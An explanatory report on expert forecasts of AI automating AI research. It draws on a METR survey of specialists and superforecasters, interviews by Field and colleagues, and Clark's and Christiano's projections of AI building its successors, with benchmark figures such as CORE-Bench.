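Evidence that AI can do month-long research brings specialists and superforecasters close together on the speed of progress. Evidence that it can do day-long tasks would have changed their views little, because many already expected it. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

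The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving within a year and an increase in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups thought such events would be more likely if progress sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap between their forecasts remained. Specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability, and expected enormous effects on energy use. Superforecasters were divided about what the acceleration would mean, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst. The disagreement between the two groups resembles the one between Kokotajlo and Lifland on one side and Erdil and Barnett on the other.

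The survey's eighteen respondents are too few to give precise figures, and METR warns that some of their answers differ by several orders of magnitude. The survey also came before METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic. That finding does not settle the main question, because it concerns one company and the survey asked about two full years. But the baseline in METR's comparison was probably already faster than the 2018–2024 pace, so the threshold may be closer than a doubling suggests.

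Field and colleagues held their interviews in August and September 2025, also before the recent evidence. Eleven of the 25 researchers worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were at universities. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes on larger parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what follows, with company researchers more inclined to expect explosive growth and academics more sceptical. Company researchers are worth listening to because they see the newest tools, but they also have more to gain from believing in those tools.

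Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers or workshops on self-improving AI. Those who agreed to take part had probably thought about the subject more than most and taken it more seriously.

Before METR's report, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably at a smaller scale than the leading models.

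Clark argues that most AI research is engineering. Researchers enlarge a system, find what breaks and fix it, and only occasionally come up with an idea like the transformer. AI is already good at much of the routine work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can rerun the experiments in published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. By contrast, on a test of improving small language models through further training, the best AI systems scored 25–28% in April 2026, against 51% for human researchers. Clark concedes that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it could still improve itself without them, only more slowly.

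His forecast concerns the date of automation and includes no multiplier. An AI system that built its successor by patient engineering would meet his definition even if the successor took as long to build as today's models do. Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued for a gradual takeoff, now goes further. He said in lectures in November that he expects much faster gains in AI's abilities within the next year or two as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). That could soon mean billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster, though he, too, gives no figure for how much faster AI would improve.
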